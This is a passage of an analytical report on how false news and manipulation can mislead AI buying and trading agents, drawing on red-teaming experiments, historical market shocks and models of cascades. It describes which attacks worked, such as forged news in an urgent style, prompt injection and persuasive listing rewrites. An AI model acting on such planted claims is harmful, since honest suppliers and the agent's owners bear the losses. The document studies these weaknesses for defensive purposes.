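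Moving a product from the second row of the page to the first also raised its chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 about as much as halving its price. Position effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain text list, which is closer to what a procurement agent would read, and telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce them. In the restaurant market, by contrast, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, whatever order the search listed them in. The difference may come from the tasks, since the shopping agent had to pick from a page of eight products, while a restaurant agent had three listings and could ask questions. A false claim that moves the valve maker from second to ninth place in a ranking could therefore hurt it through its lower position as well as its lower score.

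Sellers can also influence these agents without lying. When a second AI model rewrote one product's description, under instructions not to invent features, that product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A firm that lost sales because a competitor rewrote its own listing would have trouble telling whether the cause was the rewrite or false claims about the firm.

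### False news and trading agents

Unlike the shops, share trading resembles supplier screening in that the false claim is about a named company and arrives as news rather than as a competitor's advertising.

Wang and Saxena (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Their agent, a short program built on GPT-4o-mini, read price data and news about one of 15 US companies and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one false or misleading item to the news and ran the agent again. Across 3,750 runs with 25 different items, the decision changed 62% of the time. With no added item, the agent repeated its original decision in all 150 control runs, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

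Text containing orders for the agent succeeded only 14% of the time. In the restaurant market, by contrast, prompt injection was the most powerful attack on the weaker models. Wang and Saxena argue that the agent has a fixed goal that a stray command doesn't override, but acting on news is part of that goal. A procurement agent instructed to watch for adverse media would also be vulnerable to false news.

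Two of the false items, each about 30 words long, changed the decision in every run for every company. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. When the researchers removed the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the accusation was the same. Hedged wording reduced it by 60% to 80%. These comparisons used only one company and five runs for each wording, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger test. If the pattern holds, the agent was responding to the style of a news report, which a forger can copy.

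The agent was better at checking which company a report was about. Reports that named a different company from the one under consideration changed only 7% of its decisions. This check would help against a misfiled story, but it wouldn't have helped Wolf River Electric, because the false summaries used its name.

Some other results are less alarming for suppliers. A false report of an SEC investigation, probably the closest item to the lawsuit in the valve maker example, changed 29% of decisions. False good news generally changed more decisions than false bad news. An invented earnings success changed 71% of them, while an invented disappointment changed 22%. This is largely because the agent usually owned no shares in the company and wasn't planning to buy any, so when the news was bad it had no shares to sell and no purchase to cancel.

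A company that already buys from the valve maker is more like an investor who owns the shares. Wang and Saxena's main agent planned to sell any shares it owned anyway, so its results don't show whether false bad news would prompt a sale. In their smaller test, GPT-5 ignored the false reports about executives at two companies in which it had no position, but the same reports reversed its decision between 33% and 100% of the time at three companies whose shares it already held. This is the closest result in these experiments to an agent dropping an existing supplier, but it comes from only 18 runs.

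Two other tests found smaller effects. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made subtle changes to real news about Bitcoin, such as altering a figure or a cause, and fed the altered news to a trading agent over 60 days of 2023 data. The agent's decision changed on 16 days. The attack also tampered with the agent's instructions to make it overconfident or fearful, which a hostile competitor normally couldn't do. Without that tampering, 14 decisions changed.

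In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed a month of trading in about 100 large US companies. One agent, free to choose its own tools and steps, earned 7.8% without news and 11.6% with real news. When the researchers added false stories, it earned 5.3%. The test covered only one month, with a starting balance of $5,000 and no transaction fees, so luck could explain much of the difference in returns.

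False news didn't always cost the agents' owners money. Liu and colleagues' agent earned 23.5% on clean news and 22.3% under their attack, but three other attack methods raised its return to between 40% and 53%. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a sustained campaign of false bad news cost the agent's owner an average of $309 on $10,000, while a campaign of false good news left the owner better off because prices happened to be rising. An owner who looked only at returns might not notice anything wrong. Similarly, a company that drops an honest supplier over a false claim and finds another at a similar price will see almost no change in its own costs, even though the supplier has lost the account.

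### Defences in the trading tests

Better models resisted some attacks but not others. On the five attacks that Wang and Saxena used to compare models, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65% of the time, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5 45%. GPT-5 did better on the two false reports about executives, where the rates were 100%, 93% and 43%, but it was more easily misled than GPT-4o by a fake panel of technical indicators.

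Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false items appeared in a separate block labelled as adversarial, but it did in 46% of trials when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. With ordinary headlines, the other three models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, changed their decisions in 60% to 72% of trials. The researchers had picked the 12 items that worked best on their original agent, so a typical false story would probably change fewer decisions. The result still makes the restaurant experiment less reassuring. Sonnet 4.5 resisted the loud advertisements and fake system messages in that experiment, but those are easy to recognise as manipulation, and it might not resist a plausible news item.

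The attack still worked every time when 240 harmless headlines were added to the feed. However, these were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. Wang and Saxena leave testing contradictory headlines for future work, which is a limitation because a wrongly accused firm would usually publish a denial.

Dividing the work among several agents helped only in some arrangements. In one, three analysts separately assessed the company's fundamentals, its price data and the mood of the news, and another agent combined their assessments for the trader. This reduced the rate of changed decisions from 75% to 9%. A chain in which a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to the trader, reduced it to 28%. When three analysts debated the news, it stayed at 74%, apparently because the discussion led them to agree on the false story. The false story reached an analyst's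 report in every run of all three arrangements. Where the defence worked, the trader received a more cautious summary and didn't act on the story.

These figures come from eight companies and one example of each type of attack. The successful arrangement also depended on other evidence to check the story against, in this case price data. An agent that buys valves could use delivery records and test results in the same way if it has them, but it may have only the story for a supplier it has never used.

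The evidence for the remaining defences is thinner. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price history, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 out of 60. In Wang and Saxena's tests, 28% of decisions changed under a cautious trading policy, compared with 70% under an aggressive one. Yan and colleagues credit a fixed sequence of steps with protecting their second agent, which earned 5.8% while reading false news. But they don't report a run of that agent without false news, and it kept almost three quarters of its money in cash on average, which limited how much it could lose to a false story.

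### What has changed with newer models

No rerun of Magentic Marketplace with 2026 models seems to have been published. A later round of the mock-shop study, reported in a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. These models also preferred products that were cheaper, had higher ratings or had more reviews, favoured the shop's own recommendations and penalised sponsored items. The poster doesn't give effect sizes, so it is unclear whether a tenth of a point still matters as much.

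Most of the 2026 experiments with buying agents test whether they trust bad suppliers, which is the opposite error from rejecting good ones. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models run a simulated online business for a year, and some of their suppliers are frauds. One kind charges for a full order but delivers only part of it. GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with such suppliers and, in the recorded example, never compared its orders with the stock in its warehouse. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the supplier in that example for one quote and didn't buy. A model could avoid these frauds through good judgement or by distrusting every supplier, and we could only tell which by counting the honest suppliers it turned away.

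*Business Arena* (2026) has a similar design, with 831 suppliers whose reliability an agent has to learn from their deliveries. *DRNOISE* (2026) is more relevant to false claims. It gives research agents a set of documents, one of which is misleading. In one task, the agent has to identify which of several suppliers had both a current safety certificate and a record of on-time deliveries. To answer correctly, it has to combine information from a vendor directory, certificate dates and shipping records, while the misleading document points to the wrong firm. A procurement agent would need the same skill to establish that a claim against a supplier is false.

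Sellers are getting agents too. In *Toolflation* (2026), competing seller agents repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of software tools, and buyer agents chose from the descriptions alone. The sellers' claims grew over time. With four of the five seller models, the growth was mild and mostly added details that the tool's record supported, but none of those four removed claims that the record contradicted. Other researchers are looking for ways to penalise dishonest sellers, as in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026). If exaggeration becomes normal, a firm with an accurate description may look worse than its competitors even when nobody has said anything false about it.

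### From restaurants to valves

There appears to be no documented case of an autonomous agent dropping a real supplier over a false claim. The customers who left Wolf River Electric were people. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, classes the restaurant experiment as a hazard and reports no direct harm, but it covers only that experiment. Field trials have tested other things. Anthropic's Project Vend, which Bansal and colleagues cite, tested whether Claude could run a small shop.

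The lack of cases is weak evidence that AI buying agents don't act on false claims about sellers, since rejected suppliers seldom learn the reason. A supplier that suspected a false claim was the reason would need the buyer's records to prove it.

Industrial purchasing has some protections that the simulations leave out. *Flowr* (2026) describes a purchasing system for supermarket chains in which an agent chooses suppliers on quality history, delivery reliability and price, and a person reviews its draft orders. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tests nine models in supply-chain bargaining, deliberately excludes the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround real systems. A long relationship with a supplier should also help. A manufacturer can check an accusation against years of deliveries, and if it replaces its valve supplier, it may have to test the new valves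 and adjust its equipment. The restaurant agents had never bought from any of the restaurants and could switch freely.

But a restaurant customer also has much less to lose. The worst result in that market is a wasted meal, and the utility formula has no term for a supplier's fraud or legal trouble. Suppose forged test certificates would cost a manufacturer $1 million and switching to a new valve supplier would cost $50,000. In the earlier example, the AI summary's claim that the supplier had been sued over forged certificates had a 23% chance of being true. If the agent assumes that a real lawsuit would mean the certificates were forged, the expected loss from keeping the supplier is $230,000. Switching would therefore save money on average, even though the claim is probably false. The agent could also look up the lawsuit first, which would cost far less than either choice. The restaurant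 market has no court records, so the experiment couldn't test whether an agent would check them.

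## What happened when stock markets traded on false news?

Between 2008 and 2025, false claims about United Airlines, the White House, the French construction group Vinci and American tariffs each moved prices within minutes as investors traded on them. Reporters, regulators and economists have reconstructed some of these episodes almost minute by minute. These cases are famous because prices moved, so we can't use them to estimate how often false news fools traders. They are more useful for studying how a false claim gets past people whose job is to check it, and how much damage remains after a correction.

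### United Airlines, September 2008

United's parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and emerged from it in 2006. In 2008 an old Chicago Tribune report of the filing reappeared on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. According to Google's account in *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), the company's crawler visited the newspaper's business page at 1:17 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September and found nothing unusual. Nineteen minutes later it found a new link to the old story in a box of popular articles. The article had no dateline, but the page had that day's date at the top, so Google News indexed the story as new.

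Nothing happened for about 33 hours. *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, notes that United's shares barely moved in the first 83 minutes of trading on Monday. Then a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter that follows the bonds of troubled companies, did a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, the reporter saw the recent date on the page and took the story for current news. At 10:53 the reporter posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, where many professional investors read news and prices. The old story gave United's share price as 97 cents, a clue to its age, since the shares were then trading at about $12.

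United's share price began to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's close. It had recovered to about $8 when the Nasdaq exchange halted trading at 11:07. Trading resumed at 12:30, after United had denied the story, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day.

By then any investor could find out that the story was six years old. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked how long the shares stayed too low. To answer this, they had to estimate the price United's shares would have had without the false story. They started from a simple model of the shares' returns:

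United's return = constant + a × market return + b × airline return + c × oil return + remainder

All returns are relative to a risk-free interest rate. The market return comes from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the airline return comes from a worldwide airline index. Carvalho and his co-authors estimated a, b and c from price changes over 15-minute intervals between March and 5 September 2008, and the model explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns. They then put in the actual returns on the market, the airline index and oil from 8 September onwards, set the remainder to zero, and added up the predicted returns, starting from Friday's closing price.

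Over the rest of that week, United's share price differed from the predicted price by 19% on average and by as much as 25%. It returned to the predicted price only on 16 September, the seventh trading day counting the day of the false story. The model then tracked the price closely for more than a week, which makes it less likely that the earlier gap was a fault in the model.

Carvalho and colleagues could not explain the delay. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September seems not to account for it, because adding bank shares to the model barely changed the result. Trading volume in United's shares was not unusually low, so a shortage of traders doesn't explain it either. One theory is that investors assume the worst when they are unsure how good their information is, but the data fitted only part of this theory. The figure of seven days is an estimate from a single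 event, and the method counts the effect of any other news specific to United that week as an effect of the false story.

The story also hurt companies it didn't accuse of anything. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell 26% to 32% at their lowest points and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%. They too took about a week to return to their predicted prices. Traders evidently took the story as bad news for the whole industry, although a rival's bankruptcy can help an airline by removing a competitor. Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014), in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, found that airlines and United's suppliers together lost $4.2 billion in market value. The suppliers and the other airlines rebounded after the correction, while United's own shares stayed down for four days. The two studies disagree about the other airlines partly because Marshall and his co-authors used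 broad industry indices rather than individual airlines. They also measured United's recovery against its price before the story, not against a model.

### The White House, April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) names the hackers as the Syrian Electronic Army. *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015) reports that the Dow Jones index fell 143.5 points and the companies in the S&P 500 lost more than $136 billion in value. The fall was only about 1%. The AP quickly disowned the tweet, and prices recovered within minutes.

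This claim was unusually easy to disprove because anyone at the White House could see that the building was intact. A claim about a company's accounts takes longer to check.

### Vinci, November 2016

At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office received an email that appeared to be a press release from Vinci. It announced that an internal audit had found €3.6 billion of irregular transfers, that Vinci would report losses for 2015 and the first half of 2016, and that it had fired its finance director. The forgers had built a copy of Vinci's website at a similar address, vinci.group, and named Vinci's real spokesman as the press contact, with a false phone number. (One of the two stories that fooled Wang and Saxena's trading agent every time was very similar.)

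Bloomberg published its first headline 64 seconds after the email arrived. Within eight minutes the shares had fallen by more than 18%. AMF's *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), the French financial regulator's ruling, reports that at 16:08 a colleague who used to cover Vinci warned the two journalists responsible that someone had sent out a fake Vinci release in 2014. He looked at the new release and noticed that its web address was wrong. By 16:10 Bloomberg had reached the real spokesman, who denied everything. Bloomberg began to delete its headlines and publish corrections at 16:14.

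At 16:27 a second fake email arrived, in which Vinci appeared to denounce the first as disinformation. Its claim that the finance director still had his job was true. Vinci issued its official denial at 17:02. The exchange's automatic safeguards had interrupted trading three times, twice as the price fell and once as it rose, and the shares closed about 4% down.

The regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019 for spreading information it should have known was false. An appeal court cut this to €3 million in 2021 because Bloomberg had corrected itself quickly, and France's highest civil court upheld the lower fine in *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024). That judgment lists several warning signs. The release used sensational language and legal phrases typical of English, while Vinci normally wrote to Bloomberg only in French. It also denied rumours of insolvency,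 which were improbable because Vinci had reported healthy finances less than a month before. The journalists had not read the whole 590-word release, and they should also have checked the sender's address and Vinci's own website, where the release did not appear.

Bloomberg had software that flagged emails from unknown senders. But according to the AMF, it recognised the addresses of only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index, and Vinci wasn't among them. A genuine Vinci release would have set off the same warning, which a journalist could dismiss with one click. One of the two journalists didn't use the software. A warning that appears for nearly every email, true or false, has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gives almost no evidence about whether an email is genuine.

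Bloomberg argued that the fine demanded near-infallibility from a news agency. In a letter supporting the company, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that Bloomberg was the first to expose the fake and the only organisation that the regulator pursued (RCFP, 2021). Batinfo, a French construction news site, reported that Reuters, Dow Jones and others had also fallen for it. Nobody ever identified the forgers. The complaint about who was punished is fair, but it doesn't excuse Bloomberg's failure to check the release. Its staff needed only about two minutes once they tried to verify it. Investors who had sold in the meantime lost €6.5 million.

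### The tariff pause, April 2025

On 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, Fox News asked his economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide". *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) and *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (CNN, 2025) trace how others interpreted his answer.

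| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with roughly 1,000 followers, posts that Hassett says Trump is considering a 90-day pause for every country except China |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg, posts the same words |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
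| 10:15 | CNBC anchors read the claim on air, and it soon appears in a banner on screen |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends out an alert that cites CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the claim "fake news" |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its alert |

Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* reports a $2.4 trillion swing between 10:08 and 10:18.

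By 10:20 the claim had appeared on X, CNBC and Reuters. Reuters's only source was CNBC, which was trying to explain why prices were rising, but an investor might reasonably have thought that two major news organisations had confirmed the claim. One CNBC anchor said on air that they were still trying to find the source. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, a CNBC employee put the report in the banner, wrongly believing that someone had confirmed it. The version that Reuters picked up therefore left out the anchor's doubt.

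Czopek reports that the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal they had judged the headline credible "given the market movement". But if other traders were already buying because of the same headline, their purchases were not evidence that it was true.

Nobody has found the original source of the headline. Hammer Capital told NBC News that it had seen the headline on CNBC and Reuters, but could point only to a Reuters post published nine minutes after its own. It later said that trading desks had been circulating the headline at 10:09, which would fit the early rise in prices. An image of a supposed Goldman Sachs note with the headline also circulated, but the bank found no evidence that it was genuine. The person behind Hammer Capital said they had traded on the swing, which gives them a possible motive but doesn't show that they invented the story.

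Two days later, Trump did suspend many of the tariffs for 90 days and raised those on China. The average stock rose about 8.3% that day, according to *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026). The headline was still false on 7 April, because Hassett had not said what it attributed to him. But software that rates sources by whether their predictions come true would count the headline in Hammer Capital's favor, and might give the account's next claim more weight.

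### Did algorithms do it?

Many accounts of the AP hack blame the crash on trading software that scans the news. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) states as fact that trading bots used the tweet as a signal within seconds. D'Errico, Stefani and colleagues (2013), in *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation*, say only that automated trading probably contributed. R&D World concedes that nobody knows for sure what caused the crash.

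The timing raises doubts about whether algorithms that read the tweet started the selling. Fortune (2013) reported an analysis by Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex. He found that the first high-speed trading firms reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet, although most of their algorithms respond to data within milliseconds. He therefore thought that people had made the first trades. This is one analyst's inference, and some programs may have waited for other accounts to repeat the tweet. Algorithms may also have deepened the fall by reacting to the price, even if none of them read the tweet.

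There is better evidence that algorithms can trade on a misreading. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018), in *First to "Read" the News*, studied software that almost instantly labels articles for traders as good or bad news for a company. They used articles it had mislabelled to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the news itself. Share prices and trading volumes responded to the label, but the resulting price distortions were small and the market corrected them quickly. The effect was strongest for press releases, which are easier for software to interpret, so a forged one like Vinci's might be especially effective.

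Google's software gave the old United story a new date, but a person found it, believed it and posted it where investors would see it. United's shares did not fall when the market opened on Monday, as they should have if trading programs had been searching the open web for bankruptcies and acting on what they found. Lei and Li (2012), in *Short‐lived information and order strategies*, suggest that a type of order used to trade quickly across several exchanges may have magnified the error, but both people and programs can use such orders. NBC News attributes much of the buying in April 2025 to algorithms but gives no trading data. CNN's reporter heard traders cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at 10:12.

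Software probably made some of these price swings faster or larger. The published accounts don't show who placed each order, so researchers can't use them to work out what share of the trading was automatic. But people passed on the false claims about United, Vinci and the tariffs, and several of them were journalists whose rules required them to check. Keeping a person in a purchasing process therefore gives little protection if that person has a minute to decide and can click away a warning.

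### Where the comparison with purchasing fails

Because share prices are public, United and Vinci could see within minutes that something was wrong, and so could journalists, regulators and the exchange. If a procurement agent rates a supplier lower because of a false claim, the supplier can't deny the claim because it doesn't know what the agent read.

Investors also had a reason to correct the error. Someone who bought United's shares at $3.00 and sold them at the close made $7.92 a share, and purchases like these helped push the price back up, though it took a week to recover. A wrongly rejected supplier has no comparable group of buyers looking for a low price. A buyer who knows the claim is false might get a discount from a valve maker with idle machines, but would first have to find out that other buyers had rejected the firm and why.

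The losses also fall on different people. A dropped supplier loses sales, whereas a low share price for a few days takes no money out of a company's bank account. Investors who sold at the bottom bear most of that loss. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011), in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?*, consider a week a long delay for share prices but probably not for companies' investment decisions.

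Trades are also easy to reverse. An investor who sold United's shares by mistake could buy them back the same afternoon, though perhaps at a higher price. But suppose one of the valve maker's customers spends $50,000 on switching to another supplier and then learns that the accusation was false. Switching back would cost money again, and if the new valves work well, the customer may sensibly stay with the new supplier even though the valve maker has been fully cleared.

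The comparison with stock markets makes purchasing look more dangerous than it has to be in one respect. Traders and news agencies compete on speed, and anyone who stops to check a report may find that the price has already moved. A manufacturer choosing a valve supplier can usually spend a day reading a court docket without losing anything.

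## How does one false claim reach many buyers?

If one customer drops the valve maker by mistake, the firm loses 2.5% of its sales, which it can probably survive. It might not survive if 20 customers made the same mistake in the same month. Many customers can make the same mistake at once because they read copies of a single report, imitate one another, rely on the same data or similar models, or use agents that read claims other agents wrote.

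### Copies of one report

In the earlier screening example, one supplier in 100 had a serious problem and a report had a likelihood ratio of 18, so one report raised the probability of a problem from 1% to 15.4%. If two more sources reach the same conclusion independently, the likelihood ratios multiply:

posterior odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 ÷ 99

That is a probability of 98.3%. But if the other two sources copied the first, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 15.4%. An agent that counts sources finds three in both cases, so in the second it would drop a supplier that is about 85% likely to be innocent.

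Many sources are partly independent. Suppose each of the other two outlets copies the first report half the time and otherwise investigates as reliably as the first outlet did, catching 90% of real problems and wrongly reporting 5% of clean firms. Such an outlet repeats the claim 95% of the time if the problem is real and 52.5% of the time if it isn't. Its report therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and all three reports together give a probability of about 37% that the problem is real. An outlet that investigates half the time thus adds little evidence, unless the agent can tell when it investigated.

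Several reports that seem separate may all have copied a common source. This can happen innocently, as when Reuters repeated CNBC's tariff headline in April 2025, or someone can arrange it deliberately. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation in which paid services filled the web with promotional articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. The same services could presumably spread an accusation. Copies can also stay online after the first publisher deletes its story, and they may then look more independent because the original page is gone.

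### Following other buyers

Buyers can also make the same mistake without reading the same report, if they can see what other buyers did. An information cascade begins when it makes sense for a buyer to follow earlier buyers regardless of its own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the standard model. In a purchasing version, buyers decide one after another whether to keep a supplier that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each buyer makes one private check, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier buyers did but not what they found.

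1. The first buyer follows its own check.
2. The second buyer can infer the first buyer's result from its decision. If its own check agrees, it does the same. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both of them dropped the supplier. The third buyer infers that the first found a problem and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh its own check, so it drops the supplier even if that check found nothing wrong.
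4. The fourth buyer learns nothing from the third, which would have dropped the supplier in any case. It is in the same position as the third buyer and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after it.

If the first two buyers disagree, the third starts afresh with its own check. When each check is right with probability p, the chance that a long line of buyers ends up dropping a good supplier is

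(1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

which is 24.7% when p is 0.7. A single buyer relying on its own check would be wrong 30% of the time, so a long line of buyers does only slightly better than one. If 40 buyers had pooled their checks and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than 1% of the time.

The even odds in this model make false accusations look more dangerous than they usually are, since most suppliers are clean. Suppose instead that 1% of suppliers have a serious problem and, as in the earlier example, that a bad supplier would cost a buyer $1 million and switching would cost $50,000. A buyer should then switch once the probability of a problem passes 5%. With the screen described above, if one earlier buyer dropped the valve maker, a second buyer whose own check is clean should put the probability at 1.9% and stay. If the first two buyers both dropped it, a third buyer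 with a clean check should put the probability at 25.6% and switch.

If each buyer's screen wrongly flags 5% of honest suppliers, the first two buyers will both flag a given honest supplier in one case in 400 when their errors are independent, but in one case in 20 when they use the same data. The third buyer, which takes the two decisions for separate evidence, then follows them. Shared data can therefore start a cascade that independent errors rarely would.

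*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people behave this way. Patients refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and employers in field experiments treated a gap in a job history as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant. A procurement agent could similarly treat a short customer list as a sign that other buyers had rejected the firm. Several banks refused Finsbury Park Mosque after HSBC closed its account. This may have been a cascade, or the banks may have read the same World-Check entry, and an outsider could not tell which.

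A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on a few early decisions. One convincing piece of public information, such as a court's statement that no lawsuit exists, can outweigh them. If buyers could see one another's findings as well as their decisions, the evidence would keep growing and they would eventually judge the firm correctly. A shared supplier database that records only "dropped" leaves out those findings.

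### Do language models follow the crowd?

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested herding among AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, each AI agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers ran 13 models, with 12,960 agents for each.

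Agents that saw the counts made different recommendations from agents of the same model that didn't. On the researchers' measure, the average shift was about nine times as large as among the people in Music Lab when songs appeared in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular songs came first. When the most popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models. People partly corrected their early mistakes in 15 of 16 groups, but the models did not do so consistently.

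The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to music while the agents read lyrics, and each group of agents used a single model. Stronger models followed the crowd less, and when the popular songs came first, GPT-5 followed it about as much as people did. The agents also couldn't look up the right answer for a song, whereas they could check a claim about a lawsuit against the court docket.

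*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises an earlier study of herding that gave a model a ready-made tally of other agents' answers. When agents instead had to infer one another's views from a discussion, the herding shrank considerably and in some set-ups disappeared. This is reassuring about agents that talk to each other, but less so about supplier databases, since an entry such as "12 buyers have dropped this firm" is a ready-made tally.

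### One feed and 40 customers

Suppose each of the valve maker's 40 customers has a 5% chance of wrongly dropping it this year. On average, it loses two customers, or $500,000 in sales, whether or not the customers' errors are correlated. But the correlation affects how much it could lose in a bad year.

| How the customers get their information | Average loss | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing 10 or more | Chance of losing all 40 |
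|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each errs independently | 2 | 13% | About 1 in 48,000 | Practically zero |
| Four separate feeds with ten customers each | 2 | 81% | 19% | 1 in 160,000 |
| One feed for everyone | 2 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

With one feed, the valve maker usually has a better year than it would with independent customers, but in one year out of 20 it can lose its whole business. Four feeds almost remove that danger but make losing ten customers more likely than one feed does. A customer that looks only at its own results can't tell these arrangements apart, because its error rate is 5% in every row.

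Researchers call this dependence on one decision system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Under fairly general conditions, there is an algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, although both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

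If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second is the one harmed, because it gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often prefer someone other than the first firm's pick and get its own first choice. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either one is better on average than the runner-up.

This result depends on each candidate taking only one job. The valve maker can serve 40 customers, so one customer's order seldom makes it unavailable to the others. A more accurate shared screen would therefore usually help every buyer. The result matters more when good suppliers have full order books. The danger of being rejected by every buyer doesn't depend on this assumption, and Kleinberg and Raghavan treat it as a separate concern.

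Some researchers think these worries are exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be excluded from every opportunity. (Raghavan also co-developed the 2021 model.) *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the total loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But one firm can fail even when the total loss is small. If all 40 customers move to another competent valve maker, the accused firm closes, but the market as a whole loses little beyond the cost of switching.

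### Different models, similar mistakes

Buyers who use AI models from different companies may still accept the same false claim, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

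They also simulated 20 firms that screened job applicants with randomly chosen models and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Random choice is a strange standard, though, because all 20 firms were filling the same job and ought to agree about unsuitable applicants. If they had all ranked the applicants perfectly, they would have excluded the same 75%. The simulation shows that the models agreed, but not how many of the excluded applicants deserved an interview.

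Other tests measure agreement only among wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

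Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, which is closer to what a procurement agent might do. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

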